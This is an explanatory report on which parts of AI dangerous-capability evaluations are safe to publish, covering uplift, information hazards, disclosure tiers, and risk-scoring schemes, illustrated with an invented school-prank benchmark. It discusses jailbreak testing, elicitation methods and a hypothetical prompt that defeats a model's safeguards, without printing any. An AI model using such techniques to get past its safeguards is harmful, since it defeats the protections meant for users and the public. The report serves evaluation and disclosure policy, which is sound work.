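# Which AI benchmark results are too dangerous to publish

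## What a benchmark result contains and how it can help an attacker

AI developers, government institutes and independent research groups test AI systems before and after release, and they publish many of the results. Most tests measure ordinary abilities such as mathematics, translation or programming, but some measure whether a system could help a person cause harm, for example by building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Regulators and customers want the results of these harm tests because they show how dangerous a system is and whether its maker's precautions work. An attacker, meaning anyone who intends to cause such harm, may also want them.

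A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare AI systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes benchmarks from red-team exercises and controlled studies in its taxonomy of biological safety tests. In a red-team exercise, experts probe a system interactively and change tactics as they go. In a controlled study, some people attempt a task with the AI system and others with ordinary tools such as internet search. Any of these methods can serve as a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether an AI system can help cause severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine abilities that such tests should look for, including cyber-offence, deception and weapons acquisition. The paper is concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds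 of billions of dollars.

A benchmark score describes the system. Uplift describes the person using it: the increase in someone's ability to cause harm, compared with what they could do without the system. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring it as a ratio:

U = performance of people with the AI system ÷ performance of people without it

If volunteers complete 20 percent of a task with a search engine and 60 percent with the AI system, U is 3. A ratio of 1 means no uplift. If the people without AI score zero, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues say that result calls for the closest scrutiny, because the system has enabled an attacker to do something they could not do without it. A system can do very well on a benchmark and still have a ratio near 1 if a search engine would have supplied the same answers. Definitions of uplift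 vary. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance as uplift, the UK's AI institute reserves the term for bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another.

A publication can also give uplift, separate from the uplift given by the system it describes. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that could do harm or help someone do it. He distinguishes the hazard of specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from the hazard of a general idea, which a well-prepared reader can develop without the details. An attention hazard is the risk that publicity points harmful actors to an idea or target they would have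 overlooked, even if the facts were already in print. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard is very broad, since almost any fact could help somebody do harm. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets apart an "information hazard of concern", which an attacker could use to cause serious and widespread harm with little or no further work.

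### A benchmark taken apart

In an invented example, a headteacher worries that AI systems will help pupils play practical jokes on the staff, and asks a testing group to find out whether they would. The group writes 100 questions, 25 in each of four categories, and puts them to four AI systems. It gives a point for every answer that would work.

| | Food | Furniture | Noise | False announcements | Total |
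|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 25 | 22 | 22 | 14 | 83 |
| System B | 25 | 23 | 24 | 15 | 87 |
| System C | 12 | 24 | 5 | 0 | 41 |
| System D | 10 | 11 | 7 | 1 | 29 |
| Average | 18 | 20 | 14.5 | 7.5 | 60 |

The 60 in the corner is the overall score, pooled across the four systems so that nobody can single one out. The column above it gives a result for each system. The bottom row gives pooled results by hazard category, and each cell in the middle shows how one named system did on one kind of prank.

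Readers can easily conclude more from such a table than it supports. The AAIMES Network, which brings together nine countries and the European Union to improve AI measurement, uses the same two totals in its paper *What information should AI evaluators share?* as an example. The paper gives the score of 83 out of 100 a 95 percent confidence interval of 74 to 89, the range to expect if testers used a different set of similar questions, so Systems A and B may be equally good. The totals also measure what an ordinary user could get from a model only if testers left on its safeguards, the trained refusals and filters that stop it from giving harmful help. If testers turned them off, the totals measure what the model knows.

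Besides the table, the testers have the test items (the 100 questions with their answers or scoring guides) and 400 transcripts, one for each question put to each system. Of these transcripts, 240 contain a prank that works. AAIMES Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to keep such logs in full, including the record of how an automated judge marked each answer.

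They also have an elicitation method: the prompts, tools and extra training that bring out a model's full ability. System D scored 29 on plain questions. Suppose the testers then spent a week adjusting its instructions and giving it tools, and raised its score to 71. Their notes from that week are part of the result. The result also includes the threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, by what steps and with what resources. Here that person might be a bored fourteen-year-old with a phone, some pocket money and an unsupervised lunch hour. The result may also include a discovery. System B's answer to a question about noise showed that anyone can ring the school bell from the library computer, which nobody at the school had known.

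The group could truthfully say it had published its results whether it released only the number 60 or everything, including the bell. Real evaluations fall all along this range. At the sparse end, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an arrangement in which evaluators disclose that a review took place, along with the developer's name, the purpose and the dates, but publish no findings. MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, released part of its results. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 percent on plain prompts to 18.65 percent under attack. The consortium published an overall grade for each system and scores for each hazard category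 pooled across all eight. It withheld the attack prompts, the code and each system's scores by category.

### What an attacker gains

A benchmark result can help an attacker most directly by giving them usable knowledge. The prankster who gets the answer key has 100 working pranks, checked by people who know the subject. The key would be just as useful if all four systems had scored zero, so a benchmark can be hazardous to release even when its results are reassuring. The AAIMES Network points out that a useful chemical, biological or nuclear test may need detailed questions and answers about how to make a weapon. It advises describing how the testers built and checked such a set, perhaps with synthetic examples, and withholding the contents. Transcripts, in which the system wrote the answers, carry the same hazard. A new discovery is the clearest case, because an attacker could not get it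 from any other source.

Scores can also show an attacker which model to use. A pupil who sees only the 60 learns that AI systems are fairly good at pranks, but not which system to use. The totals would lead the pupil to A or B. The cell for System C under furniture reveals more, because C looks weak overall but is the best of the four in that category. If C is also an open-weight model, the pupil can run it at home with no company watching, and its maker cannot recall or repair the copies. Maple and colleagues warn that findings meant for developers may show adversaries which systems are vulnerable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a scheme for deciding who may see which part of a biological test, likewise warns against drawing undue attention to models that readily produce harmful information and have poor safeguards.

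Elicitation notes matter most to an attacker who has already chosen a model and may want to get more out of it. They would save the attacker the week of work that raised System D's score from 29 to 71, and the same techniques might work on similar systems that the testers never tried. Shevlane and colleagues urge particular caution where finding a technique took creativity, expert knowledge or long experiment. This is sensible, since publishing a technique that anyone could find in an afternoon helps an attacker little. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly distinguishes testing for dangerous capabilities, where it sees room for cooperation, from methods for eliciting more of them, which could be sensitive to share. Test items and their answers can also help an attacker, because people can learn from them and, as Shevlane and colleagues note, others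 could use an evaluation dataset to train a model.

Finally, a result can give an attacker a new idea. The pupil had only thought of food, but the category headings show that furniture is another option, and the bottom row shows that it is what AI systems are best at. Bostrom argues that an adversary has to search through an enormous number of possible ways to do harm, and that defenders who publish a list of their worst weaknesses have done the search for him. Sometimes it is enough to show that something can be done. Shevlane and colleagues repeat a remark about the 1940s, that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb was that it was possible, and they fear that published results could similarly spur investment in new weapons programmes.

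This gain is the hardest to judge. Bostrom argues that each further discussion of a threat makes the idea more salient, even if newspapers have discussed it for years. Without limits, that argument would rule out almost any public talk of risk, including the talk that gets defences built. He does not take it that far, and his paper expressly leaves aside how the harms it catalogues compare with the benefits of openness.

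### Danger, contamination and trade secrets

Testers also withhold material for reasons unrelated to attackers, most commonly to avoid contamination. Developers train language models on vast amounts of text from the internet. If the prank questions go online, the next generation of models may train on them and their answers, then score 95 from memory without having become any better at pranks. Testers sometimes plant a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that helps them detect whether a model has trained on the file, but the AAIMES Network considers it generally difficult to keep any public material out of training sets. Developers can also use released questions to generate thousands of similar ones, so withholding only a few does not help much. NIST, the US standards agency, launched an evaluation programme on blind test data in 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model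 Evaluation Program*, the purpose was to score models more rigorously and objectively than public benchmarks do.

The other reason to withhold results is trade secrecy. An evaluation can reveal how a company built its model, what it trained the model on, or what its next product will do. Companies have commercial reasons to keep this information from rivals, even when there is no risk of an attack.

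Developers and researchers often give several reasons for withholding information at once, often within one sentence. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" for leaving out the model's size, hardware and training method, without specifying which consideration applied to which detail. Maple and colleagues keep their set of attacks private both to stop developers from tuning their models to the test and to limit the spread of useful attack techniques. The Frontier Model Forum wants training data kept private because of "misuse risks, proprietary concerns, and attention hazards". According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, allows developers to redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

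Some of the mixing of safety and commercial reasons is innocent, because keeping a file secret can serve several purposes at once. Bostrom's typology includes an "intellectual property hazard", the risk that a rival firm obtains one's secrets, so a company guarding its market position can correctly say that it is managing an information hazard. A commercial secret can also matter for safety. Shevlane and colleagues worry that a developer who sees a competitor's unreleased results may rush out its own model and skimp on safety. But companies also have an incentive to blur the two reasons, because "too dangerous to publish" sounds responsible and is hard for outsiders to check, while admitting that they want to keep a result from competitors invites an argument.

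The reason for keeping material secret determines who may see it. Suppose the testers have found a prompt that gets past System A's safeguards. If they are keeping it secret because it is dangerous, System A's developer should receive it first, since only the developer can fix the fault. But if they want to prevent contamination, they should withhold it from the developer above all, because the developer does the training. Maple and colleagues address both concerns by describing the general failure to developers while protecting the test prompts. If the material is a trade secret, an outside auditor bound to confidentiality can read it without harm to anyone.

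The reasons for withholding a result also stop applying at different times. Contamination no longer matters once testers retire the benchmark, and a trade secret no longer matters once rivals catch up. A dangerous flaw may become safe to describe after someone fixes it, but a recipe for a weapon stays dangerous indefinitely. When a report explains an omission by citing "safety and competitive reasons", readers can't tell whether to ask again in a year.

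*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee sign a written justification for every restriction, covering who could misuse the material, how bad the harm would be, whether redaction would suffice and when to review the decision. A public log would record the restriction and the basic reason for it, without the content. The log needs careful wording because, as Bostrom observes, an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. The headteacher's testers could safely write that they had withheld all 100 questions to keep them out of training data, and the transcripts because they contain working pranks. An entry reading "one finding about the bell, withheld as too dangerous" would lead pupils to inspect the bell.

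## Sorting the parts of an evaluation by who may see them

The headteacher's testers can't sensibly give one answer to "should we publish the evaluation?", because the answer is different for the average score and for the bell. They first need to list every part of the evaluation and choose an audience for each. Each entry has to be narrow enough that everything in it can go to the same people. For example, "the questions" is too broad if the testers want to show the public one harmless question and withhold the other 99.

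The Frontier Model Forum published such a list for biological tests in March 2025, after discussions with experts. It has 18 entries in three tiers. Tier 1 is public. Tier 2 is for trusted networks, which can include government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers and key suppliers. Tier 3 is private, limited to the few who have to act on the information, such as the model's developer or a national security agency. The table below combines some of the entries. An asterisk marks a part that can change tier once the testers know the results.

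| Part of the evaluation | Audience | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research question and scientific field | Public | Gives context without sensitive detail |
| Type of test and general method (full method for public benchmarks) | Public | Lets outside experts assess the results |
| Participants' expertise and training | Public | Helps readers judge validity and bias |
| Models tested* | Public | Lets others compare and repeat the work |
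| Example tasks* | Public | Makes the results tangible and helps other testers |
| How the testers calculated the results* | Public | Lets scientists check the findings and build on them |
| Main findings* and full results on public benchmarks | Public | Supports trust in claims about safety |
| Limitations | Public | Prevents misreading |
| Full threat models* | Trusted networks | Lets experts discuss details without spreading them |
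| Detailed methods | Trusted networks | May include hazardous or proprietary material |
| Detailed analysis of results* | Trusted networks | Brings expert feedback, but specifics could be hazardous |
| Elicitation methods* | Trusted networks | Help others reproduce a score, but could help attackers too |
| A model's specific weaknesses* | Private | Attackers could exploit them |
| Training data used to raise a biological score | Private | Misuse, commercial secrecy and attention hazard |
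| Private test datasets | Private | Only people with a decision to make need them |

A report written for the public tier would normally include the models' names, their accuracy and the overall level of risk before and after safeguards, as well as participants' results if people took part in the study. A benchmark report would also include one example question, with any hazardous detail, such as the name of a virus, blacked out. But the Frontier Model Forum takes what it calls a precautionary approach, under which testers should share material more widely only when they have "high confidence" that doing so will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard.

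The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page, with entries up to 31 July 2026, lists no revised version of the scheme and no equivalent for tests of hacking ability. Cybersecurity does have an older scheme for labelling sensitive information of any kind, the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. Its four labels set how widely recipients may share information. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, red information is for the individual recipient only. Recipients can share amber information with colleagues and clients who need to know, green information within their community, and clear information without limit. A British government centre created the protocol in 1999, and the current version dates from August 2022. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, notes that the labels are not legally binding.

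The Forum's tiers help a tester choose who receives the material first, and the tester can use the traffic-light labels to specify what those recipients may do with it. A tester could use both, for instance by putting a red label on a threat model before sending it to a trusted network.

A trusted network may also be smaller in practice than in theory. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a network of six AI companies, while sharing between the Forum and governments is still being explored. The network's members exchange information on topics including jailbreaks, although the 2025 tiers advise against disclosing a model's specific weaknesses even to trusted networks. The companies may be sharing each weakness only after repairing it, which the tiers would allow.

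### When the results change the tier

Eight of the 18 entries have an asterisk. Testers would normally publish their main findings, but a finding that confirms a new biological threat may be too sensitive. They would also normally name the models, unless they found a weakness in one that could significantly increase biological risk. The Frontier Model Forum adds in its footnotes that some groups may also want to be vague about the scientific sub-field or the participants, depending on the results. A tester therefore can't be certain who may see ten of the 18 parts until the test is over.

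The Frontier Model Forum gives conflicting advice on whether testers should name a publicly available model when they find a weakness in it that seriously increases biological risk. In its advice on naming models, it recommends identifying any publicly available model so that outside security experts can help deal with the problem. In its advice on results, it says testers should not publish which model has such a weakness, and it makes no exception for models already released.

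The Frontier Model Forum allows testers to share a model's weakness more widely once the developer has repaired it, or after a set time, such as 12 months. After a repair, an attacker gains little from the details. The time limit stops a developer from keeping a weakness secret indefinitely by never fixing it. Before either point, testers can tell a trusted network that a model is exploitable, as long as they don't reveal which model it is or how to exploit it.

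This rule works best for a model that runs on its maker's own servers, where one fix protects every user. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model will still have the weakness after 12 months. Elsewhere, the Frontier Model Forum is stricter and says that findings pointing to an exploitable weakness should not become public until someone has fixed it. The two passages are consistent if "more widely" means within a trusted network. On that reading, an unfixed weakness could move from Tier 3 to Tier 2 after a year, but not to Tier 1.

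The Frontier Model Forum also reports an unresolved disagreement over whether testers should publish their elicitation methods. Many of the experts thought they should, but there was not enough agreement to put the methods in Tier 1. Those in favor have a good case, because a score means little to a reader who doesn't know how hard the testers tried. System D's score went from 29 to 71 with a week's work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the same difficulty in hacking tests, where outsiders struggle to compare results because developers give their models different tools and prompts. The case against publication is that the methods could help someone misuse the model and could draw attention to what it can do.

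As a compromise, the Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing the amount of effort, such as the number of hours, or a general principle, such as the use of tools. Readers would then know that System D's 71 was not a first attempt, but not whether another week would have raised the score to 90.

A daily record of scores would be more informative. If System D's score went 29, 52, 66, 70, 71, the testers had probably run out of easy improvements, but if it went 29, 35, 44, 57, 71, they had probably stopped too soon. The AAIMES Network already advises evaluators to document each change they make, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Testers could publish the effects and keep the changes in Tier 2. An attacker could still learn from the scores alone that more effort gets better results with System D, but not which changes to try.

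### Publishing more when a model seems safe

The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want evaluators to publish more detail of every kind when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. These experts argue that details of the test are less likely to help anyone do harm if the model can't do the harmful thing, and that outsiders need the details to check the claim. But if a model has crossed a danger threshold, evaluators may choose to publish little more than the overall level of risk.

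The need for checking is the better reason. Testers can show that a model can do something by getting it to do it once under fair conditions, but to show that it can't, they have to be confident that they haven't overlooked a better prompt or a useful tool. Most mistakes of this kind make a model look safer than it is. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) therefore suggests that outside assessors focus on repeating results that are surprising, safety-critical or close to a threshold, such as a developer's report that its model falls just short of a dangerous ability. To repeat such results, they may need everything from the exact prompts to the scoring rubric.

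The other reason holds for only some parts of an evaluation. The answer key to the prank test is dangerous whatever the systems score, and an elicitation method that failed on this year's model may succeed on next year's. So a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability is a reason to publish more about the method and the analysis, but not to release dangerous answers. A finding that a model is dangerous needs checking too, because the model may have seen the questions in training, and a company might not mind if people overestimate the power of its product.

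There is also a problem with the rule itself. If testers publish details only when a model is safe, readers can infer danger from the lack of details. Suppose that testers carry out 100 evaluations, of which 10 find a dangerous ability, and that they always withhold the details of those 10. How much their silence reveals depends on how often they also withhold details of the safe results:

share of silent results that are dangerous = d ÷ (d + s × (1 − d))

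Here d is the share of all evaluations that find danger, and s is the share of safe results whose details the testers also withhold. If they publish details of every safe result, s is 0 and every withheld result is dangerous. If 10 of 100 evaluations find danger and the testers withhold half of the safe results, 10 of the 55 withheld results, or 18 percent, are dangerous. If they withhold all the safe results, the figure is 10 percent, the same as d, so readers learn nothing from the withholding.

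Under the Forum's tiers, this matters less for the overall verdict than for the particulars. A developer that publishes only "high risk" has already disclosed what its silence would have implied, and regulators and the public need to know that much. But if the headteacher's testers publish average scores for food, noise and false announcements and leave out furniture, every pupil will know to look at the furniture. Other omissions can be revealing too. If a group always names the models it tests and then refers to "a recently released system", readers can work out the name from the date. If its reports usually come out within a month and one takes a year, readers may suspect that a developer spent the time fixing something.

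The asterisks make such inferences possible because their use depends on the result. Testers can avoid much of the problem by fixing the report's format before they run the test. The AAIMES Network recommends a version of this, called preregistration, as good research practice. Evaluators write and approve their experiments and a draft of the report before they start work with the model. This would also make omissions less informative. The headteacher's testers would draft a report with blank spaces for the overall average and the four category averages, and would fill in all five whatever the results. If they thought a high score for furniture would be too dangerous to print, they would leave out all four category averages from the start.

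A fixed format has to be safe to publish when the results are bad, so it will give little detail when they are good, even though the experts want detail to support a claim that a model can't do something. Testers can partly solve this by sending the full details to independent reviewers whatever the result, and publishing the reviewers' opinion on whether the evidence supports the stated level of risk. The public still couldn't check the evidence, but would have more than the developer's word to rely on. The Frontier Model Forum warns that exact replication may be impossible when it would expose sensitive techniques or company secrets, so even the reviewers may not be able to repeat everything.

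A format also can't provide for a surprise like the bell. It helps if the standard report has no heading for unexpected discoveries, because testers can then omit a discovery without leaving a visible gap. They must also not claim to have reported everything they found, which would be false. Delays can work the same way. If testers hold every report for three months, readers learn nothing from the delay, but warnings also arrive three months late.

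### Starting from openness

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute wrote for the AAIMES Network, starts from the opposite default. The UK's AI Security Institute calls it "a case for maximum transparency" in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Canadian paper says evaluators should publish at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limitations and any conflict of interest. They should withhold datasets with dangerous contents, findings from adversarial testing that would help an attacker, and enough of the test items to prevent contamination.

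The Canadian institute also distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the results with little risk of misuse. Trusted bodies, such as governments, evaluation networks and independent overseers, can get more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need detailed findings, including weaknesses, to fix their systems. Before releasing anything from a test of jailbreaks or other misuse, evaluators should work out what a reader could infer from it. They could ask a colleague who hasn't seen the private results to read the draft and guess what is missing.

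If pranks were as serious as biological attacks, both sets of advice would apply in full to the headteacher's test, and the testers might sort its parts as follows.

| Part of the prank test | Under the Forum's tiers | Under the Canadian guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, type of test and average score of 60 | Public | Public, with a confidence interval |
| Names and total scores of the four systems | Public, unless they expose a serious weakness | Public, with versions and settings, unless they would help an attacker |
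| Marking scheme and the automated judge's instructions | Outline public, details to trusted networks | Public, unless they give away dangerous answers |
| Threat model | Trusted networks | Type of user and risk public, useful steps withheld |
| Notes on System D's tools and instructions | Hours of work public, details to trusted networks | Public, unless they count as adversarial techniques |
| The 100 questions | One redacted example public, the rest private | Description public, contents for vetted people who need them |
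| Prompt that defeats System A's safeguards | Private until repair or a set time | System A's developer and trusted bodies |
| Discovery about the bell | Private | Withheld from the public |
| Who paid the testers | No entry | Public |

The two agree that the public shouldn't see the most dangerous parts, which are the full set of questions, the prompt and the bell. They disagree about the marking scheme, the threat model and the notes on System D, where nobody can be sure how much an attacker would gain. The testers can't show with high confidence that their notes would be useless to a prankster, so the Forum's default would keep the details in Tier 2. Under the Canadian default, the testers would publish them unless they could show that the notes would be useful to a prankster, which they can't.

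Much of this disagreement comes from a difference in scope. The Frontier Model Forum was writing about biology, where a mistake could be catastrophic. The Canadian institute was writing about evaluations of every kind, most of which would not help anyone do harm. The institute also makes a broad exception for misuse, saying that evaluators who publish results about jailbreaks should withhold every feature of the test that could help an attacker. A cautious tester could interpret that broadly enough to cover the notes on System D, and the two columns would then look much the same.

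Neither list has an entry for transcripts, so the testers have to place all 400 themselves. The 240 that contain a working prank clearly can't be public. The other 160 look harmless, but publishing them would reveal the questions.

The two also differ on who should hold the questions. The Frontier Model Forum sees some value in letting evaluators share private datasets with other AI developers through trusted networks such as its own, so that more companies can test their models. The Canadian institute would rather leave withheld questions with impartial third parties, to prevent contamination.

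## Estimating how much danger publication would add

Testers can't be certain how much a document like the notes on System D would help an attacker, but they can split the problem into smaller questions, some of which they can answer. They need to estimate the danger that publication adds, which is the expected harm if they publish minus the expected harm if they don't. This difference can be small even if a document sounds frightening, and large even if it looks dull.

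### The criteria

The testers should begin with what attackers could already find. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) considers information highly risky only if it gives someone a significant capacity to cause harm beyond what is already widely available. If the answer key to the prank test includes the whoopee cushion, publishing that answer adds nothing, because every pupil knows about it. Publishing the trick with the bell would add something, because it was new. Attackers might also work things out alone or hear them from each other. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) uses the term "counterfactual possession" for knowledge that an attacker would get even without the publication.

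Shevlane and Dafoe reject some arguments of this kind, including the claim that a group can safely publish a technique because another group will publish it next month. If five groups find the same technique and all reason this way, all five will publish it, even though together they could have kept it secret. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Shevlane and Dafoe would also disregard the argument that a paper adds only a small step to the existing literature. That seems too strict for a single decision, because testers can't withdraw what has already been published. But small steps add up, and any one paper could supply the last step needed to cause harm.

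Testers also need to know whether attackers lack knowledge or materials. A pupil who wants to fill the staff room with balloons already knows how, but needs 2,000 balloons. Instructions would help only if they explained how to get the same effect with 50. Writing about biology, Lewis and colleagues argue that information is less hazardous when an attacker would still lack many other things they need, and that the information hardest to discover is the most hazardous. They add that information that can replace a scarce resource may be particularly dangerous. They also advise looking ahead, because a technique that is expensive today may soon be cheap, when the publication will still be available.

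Practical skill is one thing that biological attackers lack. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that AI helps people more with digital tasks than with physical ones. In a trial with 153 participants, access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of biosecurity tasks done on a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. Written answers may therefore do little for an attacker who can't do the laboratory work. This is not settled, because the review also cites researchers who think the skill barrier is overstated, and the models in the laboratory trial are now old.

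The third criterion is how severe the harm would be and whether anyone could reverse it. A pupil who hides the chairs can bring them back, but nobody can undo the damage to the books if a pupil sets off the library sprinklers. Lewis and colleagues compare two cases. In 2013 researchers reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, and the worst plausible outcome was a new terror weapon. In 2001 an Australian team reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice, which raised the fear that someone could make smallpox resistant to its vaccine and threaten civilisation. Lewis and colleagues lean towards at least limited disclosure for the toxin, but would want a much better reason to publish the mousepox result. Publication is itself irreversible, whereas testers who withhold a result can still publish it later.

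The added danger also depends on how many people could act on the information. The sixth-former who set up the library computer would have found the bell trick without help, and the youngest pupils couldn't use it because they don't have a password. Publication helps the pupils in between, who can follow the instructions but would not have thought of them. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Its width depends on what the testers publish. A scientific insight mostly helps people who are already skilled, while ready-made code helps people with much less skill. By the same reasoning, a threat model would be most useful to a capable group with no plan, and an answer key would be most useful to someone who could not have written the answers.

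The danger therefore depends on the attackers' skill as well as their number. Lewis and colleagues see little danger in sharing an easy discovery if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because those attackers probably know it already. But if the attackers are numerous and unskilled, many of them may never have made even an easy discovery on their own.

Finally, testers should ask whether anyone can put a defence in place. The school can stop the bell trick in a minute by changing a password, but it can't do much to stop a pupil from moving the furniture once the pupil has thought of it.

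### A rough calculation

Testers can combine most of these criteria in a simple formula:

added harm = capable attackers × rise in each one's chance of success × harm if one succeeds

Suppose that 10 attackers could use a result, that publication would raise each one's chance of success by one in a million, and that a successful attack would kill a million people. Publication then adds 10 expected deaths, in the form of a roughly one in 100,000 chance that a million people will die. If nine of the 10 attackers would have learned the same thing anyway, publication helps only one of them, and the added harm falls to one expected death.

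The rise in the chance of success is the least certain of these numbers. Nobody has observed enough biological attacks to tell a rise of one in a million from a rise of one in 10,000. The table shows how the result changes if the estimate is a hundred times too high or too low.

| Rise in each attacker's chance | Expected deaths | Expected deaths if nine in ten would have learned it anyway |
|---|---|---|
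| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

Suppose the testers expect publication to save five lives, because other developers will use the result to improve their safeguards. Going by the last column, they should publish if the rise is one in a million or less, and withhold the result if it is one in 10,000. If they think the three estimates are equally likely, they should withhold it, even though publishing would be right under two of them. The average of 0.01, 1 and 100 deaths is about 34, and nearly all of that comes from the highest estimate.

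This is why Lewis and colleagues say that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution. Underestimating a very large harm does more damage than overestimating it. They add that information that clarifies the size of a hazard is very valuable. In the example, evidence that ruled out the highest estimate would lower the average to about half a death and reverse the decision.

The same arithmetic makes it easy to justify any secret, because a worried tester can always imagine a worse case and give it a small probability. One safeguard is for testers who include a pessimistic estimate of the harm to include an optimistic estimate of the lives publication would save, which might also be a hundred times their best guess.

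The formula also treats all attackers alike. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting uplift separately for different types of user, because lone attackers still lack skills and equipment, organised groups can pool both, and states have less to gain relative to what they can already do. Testers can do the calculation for each type and add the results. With the same million deaths, 10 organised groups whose chance of causing them rises by one in a million each contribute 10 expected deaths, and 1,000 lone attackers whose chance rises by one in a billion each contribute 1. If each lone attacker's chance rises by one in 10 million, they contribute 100.

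### RAND's forms and risk matrix

Few people can credibly claim that publishing a paper would raise an attacker's chance of success by one in 10 million. The framework by Atanda and colleagues, which RAND's Meselson Center developed for its own research on biological threats, uses scores from 1 to 5 instead of probabilities. The scores come from two forms, which researchers fill in at the start of a project and again at the end.

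The project's leader completes Part I, which has 10 questions and takes less than half an hour, while writing the proposal. The first question is whether the project is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known one or make an existing one worse. If the answer is no, the leader can skip the detailed questions about the hazard. If it is yes or maybe, the leader describes the information, the harm it could do, how severe that harm would be and who might cause it. The leader also proposes ways to reduce the risk and a plan for sharing the results. Other questions cover the benefits, including those unrelated to security. The center's management then decides whether the project can go ahead, and can ask a panel of independent experts for advice.

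Part II has 16 questions and takes about an hour. The team fills it in within eight weeks of starting work, and no later than the project's midpoint, because some hazards are hard to foresee before the work begins. Both forms are due again when the project ends, before the findings go through quality checks and publication. By then the researchers know what they have found, so a team that had expected only minor hazards would have to report a serious one if it had found one.

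The scoring uses eight of the questions in Part II. Four concern the likelihood of misuse, and the team answers them on a scale from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain). Atanda and colleagues adapted this scale from the standard that US intelligence agencies use for expressing probability, merging the two lowest and the two highest of its seven ranges to leave five. The other four questions come from a section on managing the consequences, which includes preventing misuse, detecting it early and tracing who was responsible. The team answers these on a scale from 1 (negligible impact) to 5 (catastrophic impact). It then averages each set of four, derives an "anchored" score from each average, and uses the two anchored scores to find a cell in a five-by-five matrix. The cell gives the risk group, and each group has a recommended action.

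| Risk group | Disclosure risk | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None | Carry on with no restrictions |
| Intermediate | Some | Do the research, but publish the results without hazardous parts such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Major | Do the research, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Major | Do not do the research |

Suppose testers find prompts that make a model much better at planning biological experiments. They score the four likelihood questions 2, 3, 3 and 4, which average 3, and the four consequence questions 1, 2, 2 and 3, which average 2. If the anchored scores are also 3 and 2, the result belongs in the intermediate group. They would publish how much the model improved and leave out the prompts, which is close to the Frontier Model Forum's compromise on elicitation methods.

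An average can hide one alarming answer, since scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1 average 2, as do four scores of 2. Managers therefore read the written answers too, and the risk group is their main consideration but not the only one. The scores also depend on who gives them. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, report that a speaker who had been through such a review said opinions varied widely with each reviewer's tolerance for risk.

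The scoring has a more serious problem with harms that are very unlikely and very large, which matter most in dangerous-capability evaluations. Atanda and colleagues point out that probabilities of 0.01 percent and 1 percent get the same likelihood score, although the expected harm differs by a factor of a hundred. All three rows of the table of expected deaths would score 1 for likelihood and 5 for consequence, whether the answer was 0.1 deaths or 1,000. Atanda and colleagues warn that this can put a threat of little concern in the intermediate group, and it could put a grave one there too. They recommend especially careful judgement for harms of this kind, which may include calculating the expected harm directly. Testers would then have to guess at probabilities like one in a million again, but only for the few results where the guess matters.

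The critical group's action also works only if someone spots the hazard early. Once the testers have found out about the bell, advice not to look for it is useless. They can only try to limit the knowledge to very few people, and even that may fail. One expert whom Atanda and colleagues consulted said that it is very difficult to control the further spread of information after giving it to a government.

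Other organisations have similar schemes for biology. *Biosecurity Risk Assessment in the Life Sciences* (2023), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, also includes a numerical scale for misuse and a matrix of probability and impact. Less guidance exists for tests that involve only computers, as most AI benchmarks do. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* (2026), written for research funders, tells them to use other guidelines for such work because its own are still under development.

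### What attackers have done with published work

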